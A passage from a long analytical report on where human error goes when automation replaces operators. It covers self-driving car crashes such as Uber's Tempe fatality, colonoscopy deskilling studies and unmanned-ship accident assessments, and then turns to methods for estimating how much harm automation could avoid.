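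The claim that AI errors differ from human ones holds up better, especially for strong models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 per cent of the Dutch puzzles that all three human judgements got wrong. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that models' errors in sentence comprehension resembled people's only when the models were neither too weak nor too strong. Even when models and people both fail, they can fail in different ways. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), models that failed to recall a string of digits still gave the right number of digits 87 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who failed.

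Some evidence also supports the claim about confidence. When medical questions had no right option, leading models often chose a wrong one even though they could decline. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) tested eight image-recognition models and found only a weak relationship between how uncertain a model was and how much people disagreed about the picture. On about half of the images in one set, people gave more than one valid answer while the models all gave the same one. These models were fairly small, so the result may not apply to the largest systems.

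None of these tests measures how often a model fails on something every adult knows, because examiners rarely ask about such basic facts. The altered riddles come closest, since people found most of them easy and models often failed. A wrong answer about the cowboy who leaves on Monday would seem unpredictable to a user, but a developer could have predicted many of these failures by checking which of the original riddles the model had memorized.

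## Where does human error move when the operator is replaced, and which human safeguards are lost?

IEEE Spectrum reports that in February 2023 a driverless Waymo taxi stopped in a San Francisco street and held up the traffic behind it because its back door was not fully closed. Presumably a passenger had pushed the door too gently. Passengers do the same in ordinary taxis, but the driver reaches back and shuts the door. Removing the driver from the Waymo eliminated driver error, but it also left nobody to correct the passenger's mistake.

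People besides the passengers can still make errors that affect a self-driving car. Engineers decide what the software should do, programmers write it, labellers mark its training images, and other staff update its maps and models. Remote assistants answer questions the software can't settle, and a supervisor usually sits behind the wheel during tests.

### Errors in operation and errors in coding

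Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, argues that "human errors in operation get replaced by human errors in coding." She says that software is full of errors, and that more complex software has more of them. In her view, human error moves from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, where it is latent and "far harder to mitigate". She blames four crashes on faulty software. A Pony.ai car hit a sign in 2021, a TuSimple lorry hit a concrete barrier in 2022, and Cruise taxis were in the other two, including the collision with the articulated bus.

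These crashes show that human error moves, but they can't show how much harm remains. Suppose drivers cause 100 crashes over a certain distance. Cummings's sentence would be true whether automated cars caused 20 crashes over the same distance or 150, as long as errors in their code caused them all.

Her only comparison is that self-driving cars seem to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as cars with drivers, relative to their use. That covers only one type of crash and doesn't show which car hit the other. In the records of Uber's test fleet from September 2016 to March 2018, another vehicle hit the test car from behind in 25 of 37 crashes and incidents. The test cars may have provoked some of these by braking oddly, but the drivers behind them may also have been following too closely.

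"Coding" is also too narrow a word for these errors. In June 2022, a Cruise taxi stopped halfway through a left turn because it predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The car was going too fast to turn and hit the taxi. A model can learn a bad prediction from its data even when the programmers made no mistake in the code. Cummings herself treats the bus collision as a maintenance problem. A model that works in a city with one type of bus may fail in a city with another, so someone has to keep it updated.

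A latent error can stay hidden until a situation triggers it. But unlike a driver's glance at a phone, which is over in a second, the error remains in the software, where engineers can look for it before and after a crash.

### The tasks that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a second way automation moves error. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to replace them, but leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

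Bainbridge's main examples come from industrial plants. When an experienced operator changes a plant's output by hand, he makes a few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the new level, whereas a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner when he takes over. He is also likely to take over only when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. He also knows the plant's current state less well than a manual operator would. Manual operators sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

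Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happened. An alarm helps, but then someone must notice when the alarm is broken. Some managers made operators keep a written log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

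She suggests that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. If a failure can develop within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. She concludes that if engineers can't achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. The most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

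Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies, and it does not measure how much harm these problems cause. The argument applies only where somebody is expected to step in. A company can avoid these problems by removing that person, but it then misses any errors the person would have caught.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving software. An employee, the safety driver, was in the car to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

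| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
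| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and begins a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The sensors worked, but the software failed to recognise the object they had detected and to predict where it was going. Whenever the software changed its classification of the object, it discarded the object's previous positions and treated it as if it were standing still. A person who can't tell whether a shape is a car or a bicycle still remembers that it was further to the left a moment ago. The software was working as designed when it discarded that information, although from outside this looks like a lapse.

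Several decisions by engineers contributed to that behaviour. They had not designed the software to account for pedestrians who might be trying to cross away from a crossing. It could have predicted her path from her movement only if it had kept classing her as a pedestrian, and it never classed her as one. This was a designer's mistake that few drivers would make. Uber's training course had used motorised dummies to teach its safety drivers to look out for jaywalkers, and the drivers said they met jaywalkers routinely.

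Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software checked the hazard or left the safety driver to act, but it did not alert her that the delay had begun. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. The plan relied on a person to handle a failure that develops within seconds, which Bainbridge had warned against 35 years earlier.

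Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, compared with 39 in the actual crash. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours Volvo's product, but delaying the car slightly might have been enough to avoid her. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only 2.1 feet further to be clear of the car.

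The safety driver's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Company rules forbade using a phone at the wheel, so this was a violation, and it led to her failing to see Herzberg in time. When police re-enacted the scene at night, an officer driving slowly could see a person at the edge of the turning lane from 637 feet away, a distance the test car would have taken nearly ten seconds to cover. The officer knew where to look, but the NTSB also concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

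Uber's management had made that inattention more likely to happen and less likely to be noticed. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. The cars had inward-facing cameras, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Managers knew about the danger because they had caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule in the preceding year. The division had no safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Macrae adds that new software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track tests, and that staff who saw a danger could not halt testing.

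The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, as contributing factors. As in the American crash survey, the official cause is the last human failure before impact. A count based on official causes would classify the Tempe crash as human error, although a car with the same software and an empty driver's seat would also have hit Herzberg.

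### One fault in every car

Suppose one driver in a hundred would misread a new kind of road sign. In a town with 1,000 drivers, about ten would misread it. If 1,000 cars in another town all ran the same software, probably either none of them would misread it or nearly all would. The average number of errors could be the same in both towns, but the second town risks hundreds of errors on the day the sign goes up.

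Uber kept 40 test cars of the same model in Tempe, and by the time of the crash its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Any car running the same software version would have discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions in the same way. Cars that rely on shared equipment can also fail together. According to IEEE Spectrum, 20 Cruise cars once lost contact with the company's remote-operations centre and caused a traffic jam that trapped another driver.

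The same uniformity makes correction faster. Uber stopped testing on public roads in every city the day after the crash, whereas nobody can take all the drivers who text at the wheel off the road overnight. The company then changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, to account for pedestrians outside crossings, and to brake in an emergency without the delay. It also fixed the radar conflict so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Retraining thousands of drivers would have required persuading each one, and some would have forgotten what they learned.

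In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a later version of the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Engineers had designed the software changes with that crash in mind, which weakens the result as evidence. The changes could also have brought back the false alarms that the delay was meant to prevent. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, down from 45.

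An update corrects a fault across the whole fleet only if engineers have understood the fault. Reports of Waymo cars passing school buses in Austin continued after a fleet-wide update. An update can also spread a new fault as quickly as it removes an old one, and the school-bus problem began with such an update.

### Over-reliance and loss of skill

People who work with a machine can fail because they trust it too much or because they have lost the ability to work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish these failures. A doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion shows automation bias, an immediate failure of judgement. Over a longer period, a doctor whose software reliably finds polyps gets less practice at finding them and attends more to other tasks, such as exposing the whole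 bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues call this "skill reallocation" and consider it dangerous only if hospitals fail to maintain the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. The Tempe safety driver relied too much on the machine, but nothing suggests that she had lost the ability to drive.

The best-known evidence for loss of skill is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The study followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres and looked only at colonoscopies they performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points,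 so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Other explanations are more likely, because the study was not randomised. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Allan Tucker adds that the endoscopy department went through major changes during the study. Also, only 648 of the 1,382 later procedures were done without AI, and those patients may have differed from the patients whose procedures used it.

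A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The table shows the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

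| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved with AI. Their later rate was also better than their first, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for the patients' age, sex and other factors, and three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

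The two studies are less contradictory than they seem, because a moderate decline would fit both. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI was introduced were 0.69 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegians, the figure for polyps was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The studies also measured different things, since the Norwegian figure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, where a loss of vigilance might show first. And the Polish doctors switched between working with and without AI, because their centres kept using it for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped using it.

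Some researchers expect doctors to learn from the software. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets another colonoscopy study this way, and Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better. They evaluated only six doctors, so individual talent could explain much of the difference. Trainees matter most for Bainbridge's argument because she feared that the first supervisors of automatic plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

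Budzyń and two colleagues, including Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Norwegian trial, replied to their critics that the study was meant to generate hypotheses. They also raised a problem for trials of AI in general. If doctors in a trial's control group have become worse at working unaided because they use AI on other days, the trial will exaggerate how much better AI-assisted doctors are than the doctors patients had before AI.

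### A hundred ship accidents without a crew

In *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels*, Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017) used 100 official accident reports to assess whether each accident would have been more or less likely with nobody on board and, if it had still happened, whether the outcome would have been better or worse. To assess likelihood, they sorted the causes with a maritime version of HFACS, an accident investigation scheme built on Reason's model. To assess outcomes, they looked for signs that the crew had made a difference, for example by entering closed spaces or rearranging pipes by hand.

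Without a crew, the accident would have been less likely in 47 cases and more likely in 16. The table breaks these cases down by type. In cases not counted in either column of a pair, the crew's absence would have made no clear difference.

| Accident | Cases | Less likely | More likely | Worse outcome | Milder outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 18 | 1 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
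| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | 16 | 5 |
| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Damage to cargo | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The figures for fire and flooding outcomes are stated directly, but some of the others are inferred from descriptions. For example, 18 of the grounded ships needed outside help and a crew to work with the helpers, which counts here as a worse outcome.

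Most of the groundings had causes that a computer could in theory remove, such as a distracted officer or a badly planned route. But 11 of the 24 fires started for reasons unrelated to the crew, mostly in self-heating cargo, and seven followed technical failures after poor maintenance, a problem that could be worse on a ship with no engineers aboard. The abstract also warns of greater losses from structural failure, but the counts give little support for this. Of the 11 ships that lost stability, structural strength or buoyancy, five would have had the same outcome without a crew, and four would have had a better one because no crew members would have died.

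The fire on the container ship *Charlotte Maersk* shows how a crew can limit the damage from an accident. In July 2010, a few hours out of a Malaysian port, a chemical in one of the ship's containers exploded, probably after overheating in the sun. The crew had loaded it in line with the rules of the time, so Wróbel and colleagues judged that the explosion would have been just as likely without them. The crew turned the ship out of the shipping lane, rigged hoses, released carbon dioxide into the holds and opened containers to put out small fires. With help from other ships and an aircraft, they had the fire under control after 24 hours. About 160 containers were lost, and one sailor had trouble breathing. To do the same, an automatic system would have needed to be able to inspect and cool almost any part of the ship.

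A great advantage of an unmanned ship is that no crew can drown if it sinks. The 100 accidents killed 63 people, including rescuers. But an unmanned ship may also be unable to help others. In one collision, a crew had to abandon ship, and an unmanned vessel might not have been able to pick them up.

All these counts are judgements about ships that did not yet exist. Wróbel and colleagues assumed that the control system would handle most conditions properly, which they call somewhat idealistic. They rated only about 30 per cent of their results as having low uncertainty. Their rules also made it easier to record a worse outcome than a milder one. Groundings and collisions were underrepresented, making up 52 per cent of the sample but 73 per cent of accidents worldwide. If the study's rates held for the worldwide mix, roughly 60 per cent of accidents would become less likely and 12 per cent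 more likely.

If a ship sailed without a crew, people on shore would still make some of the errors that crews make now. When the ship met a situation it could not handle, an operator perhaps hundreds of miles away would take over and would have only sensor data to judge how the sea was affecting the hull. Wróbel and colleagues point out that operators of military drones already misread such data.

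### Recoveries that leave no record

The firefighting on the *Charlotte Maersk* is on record because the fire did serious damage. When a recovery (a human action that stops or limits harm after something has gone wrong) succeeds completely, there is usually no accident to investigate. Accident files therefore rarely include cases like a pharmacist phoning a doctor about a dose ten times too high, or a pilot noticing that a colleague has entered the wrong altitude.

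Studies that start from accidents are biased because they leave out the faults that crews catch. Suppose that 100 dangerous faults occur on a group of ships and the crews catch 95. Investigators see only the five that were missed, and find that the crew made an error in four of them. Unless a machine can catch most of the 95 faults that the crews caught, replacing the crews will lead to far more accidents, even though the investigators' findings might suggest that it would prevent most of them. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledged that their own study could not assess how often crews prevent accidents, because data on such events are not public. In one of their cases, though, a crew limited the damage from a dangerous cargo only because somebody noticed a smell.

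Estimates of the avoidable share therefore need a separate term for lost recoveries, which accident reports can't supply but direct observation sometimes can. The students Allwood watched solving problems caught most of their own execution errors, and a marker with only the finished answers would never have seen those errors. Students are a poor guide to crews or nurses, but an observer on a ward or a ship's bridge could count errors and catches in the same way.

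Companies that test self-driving cars can routinely collect data on human recoveries. When Uber's safety drivers took control, they could mark on a tablet whether the situation had been potentially hazardous. Each situation marked as hazardous is a possible recovery, although the software might have coped by itself in some of them. Uber's list of 37 crashes and incidents contains one such takeover. A safety driver steered away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered her lane, and the event was listed only because she then hit a parked car.

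## How can the avoidable share of harm be estimated before a system is deployed?

An estimate made before deployment has to start from the kinds of accidents people have now and predict what the system would have done in each. It also has to account for new accidents the system would cause and accidents people currently prevent, but accident records contain little about either.

### A worked example

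These quantities fit together as follows:

avoidable share = coverage × (harm prevented − new harm − lost recoveries)

Coverage is the share of current harm that occurs in settings where the system can operate. An analyst estimates the harm prevented by sorting past events into groups, multiplying each group's harm by the fraction the system would prevent, and adding the results.

Each event should go into only one group, defined by all the factors that contributed to it. A crash in which the driver was distracted and also misjudged a gap belongs in a group for that combination, because listing it under both distraction and misjudgement would count it twice.

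The analyst also has to weight events by severity, since preventing a scraped bumper matters less than preventing a death. Weighting can change the estimate considerably. In the Insurance Institute's recoding of the American crash survey, about 10 per cent of crashes involved an incapacitated driver. Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues report in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment* that impaired driving is involved in 28 per cent of fatal crashes. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the survey excluded the hours between midnight and 6 a.m., when drink-driving is common. Still, by removing drink-driving, an automated system probably prevents a larger share of deaths than of crashes.

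The table shows an invented example with 100 units of harm, already weighted by severity.

| Contributing factors | Harm | Fraction prevented | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention alone | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| Misjudgement alone | 25 | 40% | 10 |
| Rule-breaking alone | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Inattention with misjudgement | 15 | 94% or 36% | 14.1 or 5.4 |
| No operator error | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 67.1 or 58.4 |

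The mixed group has two possible values because an accident with two errors may have needed both of them or only one. Suppose a driver turns across the road after misjudging the speed of an oncoming car, then fails to look again while she still has time to stop. That crash needed both errors, so the machine crashes only if it repeats both. This happens in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 per cent of cases, so the machine prevents 94 per cent of such crashes.

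Suppose a driver follows a lorry too closely to stop even if she were watching, and looks away for so long that she would have hit it even from a safe distance. Either error alone would cause the crash, so the machine prevents it only if it avoids both, which it does in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 per cent of cases.

Both calculations assume that the machine's failures of attention and judgement are independent. Without that assumption, the machine could prevent between 90 and 100 per cent of the crashes that required both errors, and between 30 and 40 per cent of those that either error alone was enough to cause.

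Suppose the machine also causes 8 units of new harm, and removing the operator adds another 5 units that the operator's recoveries now prevent. The net figure is then 54.1 or 45.4. If the system can operate only in settings that account for 60 per cent of the harm, and the mix of accidents is the same there as elsewhere, the avoidable share is about 32 or 27 per cent. Operators made errors in events that account for 90 per cent of the harm, so using that figure as the estimate would overstate the benefit about threefold.

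### What epidemiologists learnt about attributable fractions

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how much disease would disappear without a particular cause. Their usual measure is the attributable fraction:

attributable fraction = (overall risk − risk among the unexposed) ÷ overall risk

If there are 10 crashes per million trips overall and 8 per million when the driver is attentive, the attributable fraction for inattention is 20 per cent. In *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, Levine (2006) warns against reading this as the share of cases that could be prevented. That reading holds only if a specific intervention lowers exposed people's risk to that of unexposed people and changes nothing else. For obesity, she notes that persuading people to eat better and giving them liposuction would have very different effects on deaths, although the attributable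 fraction is the same for both.

An estimate based on past crashes assumes that removing an error changes nothing else. A ban on phones and a self-driving car would both stop drivers from texting, but the ban would leave an attentive person at the wheel, while the self-driving car would also remove the driver's eyes, judgement and habits, good and bad. Self-driving cars could also change how other people behave. Shay, Khattak and Wali (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Safety of Vulnerable Road Users*, suggest that cheaper travel could lead people to travel more, and ask how pedestrians will behave if they expect cars to stop for them.

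A broad definition of the cause also inflates the fraction. Levine points out that if we counted being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer, the attributable fraction could be 100 per cent, but we would learn nothing about prevention. "Human error" is similarly broad when it covers everything from a heart attack at the wheel to a badly chosen speed.

Attributable fractions for different causes can also add up to more than 100 per cent. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) shows this with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, there are 12 cases a year per 100,000. There would be 3 if they did not smoke, 4 if they did not drink and 1 if they did neither. Smoking therefore accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75 per cent, and alcohol for 8, or 67 per cent. These add up to 142 per cent, but giving up both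 would prevent only 11 of the 12 cases. On the simplest reading, 6 of those 11 cases needed both smoking and alcohol, so they are counted under each.

Forgetting this overlap has led people to false conclusions. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40 per cent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes and objected that much less than 40 per cent was left. Rothman and Greenland agree that many scientists thought the figure too high, but they call this rebuttal fallacious because each case can have several causes. The Maine resident who argued against vehicle inspections made the same mistake. He assumed that better tyres and brakes could prevent no more than the share of crashes not assigned to drivers.

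### A third of crashes, or 72 per cent?

The best-known attempt to estimate the avoidable share for cars comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) recoded data from the survey behind the 94 per cent figure. They sorted the driver-related factors that contributed to each crash into five types, instead of using only its single critical reason.

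A case in Mueller (2022), *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, shows the value of using all the factors. A Toyota Camry with no tread on its rear tyres was going downhill round a bend in the rain, near the speed limit, when it slid on standing water and hit a utility pole. The original investigators gave the tyres as the critical reason and listed speed and the wet road as associated factors. Bald tyres, rain and speed also contributed to the pickup truck's crash, but of the two crashes, only the pickup's counts towards the 94 per cent.

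The table gives Mueller and colleagues' results, with examples from IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020).

| Factor type | Examples | Share of all crashes | Result assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving only | Distraction, blocked view, late recognition of a hazard | 23% | Prevented |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% | Prevented |
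| Planning and deciding | Wrong speed for the conditions, aggressive driving, following too closely | 41% | Could remain |
| Execution and performance | Wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrection | 23% | Could remain |
| Predicting | Misjudged gap or speed, wrong assumption about another road user | 17% | Could remain |

The top two rows add up to 33 per cent, the share of crashes that self-driving cars would avoid if they perceived hazards perfectly and could not be incapacitated, but otherwise made the same errors as people. The other 67 per cent could remain. The shares in the last three rows overlap because one crash can involve several types of error. IIHS also assumed that every vehicle was self-driving and that none of their systems malfunctioned.

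Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition that includes self-driving car companies, replied the same day. In its *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020), PAVE objected that developers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws. According to PAVE, those behaviours accounted for 38 per cent of crashes, so cars that obeyed the law would prevent 72 per cent. That total adds the 38 per cent to a figure of 34 per cent from the first release of the study. Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* breaks the 34 per cent down into 24 per cent for perception and 10 per cent for incapacitation. With the figures in the journal, the total would be 71 per cent.

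Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent* reports that PAVE also likened the study to saying that a marble won't roll far if it isn't round. This is a fair criticism of headlines that presented 33 per cent as a forecast. Developers try to make cars respond safely to what they perceive, so a self-driving car is unlikely to reproduce every human error of planning, prediction and control.

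The 33 per cent figure is too high if the sensors sometimes fail, if the software misinterprets what they detect, as it did in Tempe, or if the cars cause new crashes. It is too low if the cars make better decisions than people. It also excludes crashes that combined a perception error with another type of error, some of which better perception alone would have prevented. For example, a driver who was both distracted and speeding might have braked in time if they had been paying attention.

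PAVE's figure also assumes that a car that obeys the law would avoid every crash involving speeding or an illegal manoeuvre. But the investigators judged that the Camry was going too fast for the conditions, even though it was near the speed limit when it slid. If the study counts such cases as speeding, as seems likely, obeying the limit would not prevent all of them. The car would need to recognise standing water and slow down enough.

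The other assumption is that the percentages can be added. The 38 per cent is itself the sum of 23 per cent for speeding and 15 per cent for illegal manoeuvres, and some drivers did both. The overlap is probably small, because Mueller's breakdown also includes following too closely (3 per cent) and other aggressive driving (3 per cent), and the four figures add up to 44 per cent, only slightly more than the 41 per cent of crashes with any planning factor.

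A larger uncertainty comes from crashes that also involved errors of prediction or execution. The last three rows of the table add up to 81 per cent, but all these crashes fall within the remaining 67 per cent, so at least 7 per cent of all crashes must have involved more than one of the three types of error. The true share may be well above that. The published percentages do not show how many of these crashes involved speeding or illegal manoeuvres, or whether each error was necessary for the crash. PAVE argued that self-driving cars also have a huge advantage over people in execution. However, simply adding the percentages for execution and prediction would bring the share of crashes prevented to 112 per cent, because crashes involving several types of error would be counted more than once.

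Tesla's rolling-stop feature gave owners a choice to put speed before safety, though a driver still had to supervise. Four months before its introduction, PAVE had thought it implausible that a developer would give riders that kind of choice. Mueller and colleagues were therefore right to treat obedience to the law as a design choice. PAVE was right that the technology does not determine most of the 67 per cent. Neither side estimated how often a particular car would make the errors in question, and PAVE conceded that "we can only guess at its ultimate impact".

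Shetty and colleagues offer a figure between the two, citing several studies that put the share of crashes caused by overt driver errors, such as speeding, drunkenness and traffic violations, closer to 50 per cent than 94. In many of the other crashes, the driver lacked information that a machine might lack too. In their example, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, and a queue of vehicles in the middle lane blocks the view of the lane beyond. The turning car and a car in that far lane may be hidden from each other until it is too late to stop.

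Software could avoid that crash by waiting until the view was clear. Shetty and colleagues calculated that a self-driving car with no radio link to other vehicles or the road would have to wait more than three minutes at such a junction to be as safe as a human driver. Few passengers would accept that, so the avoidable share depends on whether the developer chooses a longer wait, a higher risk or a different route.

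### Replaying fatal crashes in a simulator

Crash reconstruction can replace some of these assumptions with a test of actual software. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) examined fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran driverless taxis. Engineers from an outside firm, who did not know which company the work was for, used police reports, photographs and other records to reconstruct how each vehicle had moved. The researchers, who worked for Waymo, then simulated the crashes with the company's software replacing one driver at a time.

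Replacing the driver with a Waymo creates a timing problem. Suppose a driver was going 20 miles per hour over the limit when another car turned across her path. A Waymo that kept to the limit would reach the junction later, and the cars might miss each other by luck. Scanlon and colleagues therefore started the Waymo at a point where it would collide with the other car if neither reacted. They had the other car take no evasive action in the simulation, even if its real driver had tried to avoid the crash. They ran each case five times and reported the worst result.

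Of 107 fatal crashes, 72 were suitable for the test. The rest lacked records, happened on roads that later changed, or involved a vehicle or road that the test could not handle. For example, the test covered only roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour, and the software could not take the place of a motorcyclist.

In 52 simulations, the software replaced the initiator, the road user who made the first unexpected move, for example by running a red light or drifting out of lane. It avoided all 52 crashes. In the other 39, it replaced the responder, who had to react to that move. It avoided 32 of these crashes and reduced the severity of four. In one of the four, a car turned across the Waymo's path and the Waymo hit it at 29 miles per hour instead of 51, which cut the estimated risk of serious injury from 29 to 12 per cent. The last three crashes were unchanged because, in each,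 another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

These results count against the assumption that self-driving cars will make decisions like people. The original initiators had misjudged gaps, broken traffic rules and lost control, and the software repeated none of those errors. But a car designed to stop at red lights will almost certainly stop at them in a test. The result for responders is more informative because it depends on how quickly the software recognised a danger and what it did next.

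The responder simulations may have been easier than the real crashes. In 20 of the 32 crashes that the software avoided as responder, it did not need to brake or swerve hard. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that some of the original drivers may have been inattentive. They also acknowledge that the reconstructions left out most of the surrounding traffic. A lorry in the next lane, for example, could have hidden the danger from the real driver but not from the simulated Waymo.

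The simulation also used average sensor performance and a single reconstruction of each crash, and some collisions were avoided so narrowly that a small change in speed or position could have reversed the result. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which simulated what might have happened if safety drivers had not taken over, suggests assigning probabilities to a range of outcomes instead. If a reconstruction had 100 plausible versions and the software avoided a crash in 70 of them, the analyst would count 0.7 of a crash prevented. Applying the same method to takeovers would give an estimate of lost recoveries.

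A sample of fatal crashes can't be used to estimate new harm, because it leaves out the trips on which people didn't crash but the software might have. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, according to Shetty and colleagues. If the software avoided all 72 of the Chandler crashes but caused a new fatal crash every 50 million miles, replacing drivers with it would double the number of fatal crashes. Scanlon and colleagues say that their results are not a comprehensive estimate of the effect on safety, and that Waymo uses other methods to look for crashes that its cars might initiate.

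The share of fatal crashes that a fleet would prevent also depends on how many human drivers it replaces, so it can't be read directly from these results. Suppose Waymo software replaced one driver in ten at random. It would replace the initiator in 10 per cent of two-vehicle crashes and only the responder in another 9 per cent. As responder, it avoided 19 of the 26 simulated crashes with another vehicle, or 73 per cent. The share of two-vehicle crashes prevented would be about 0.10 + 0.09 × 0.73, or 17 per cent. IIHS's estimate avoids this problem by assuming that every car is self-driving, which will not be true for a long time.

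A follow-up by Waymo, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, compares the software with a model of a human driver who is always attentive, using the reconstructed responder crashes except those in which the car was hit from behind. This isolates what the software adds beyond paying attention. The result depends on the model driver, since one that reacts slowly or brakes gently would make the software look better. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) calculates the probability that a skilled, attentive driver could not avoid a collision, and finds that it depends strongly on the choice of driver model.

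### Counting the people a car could detect

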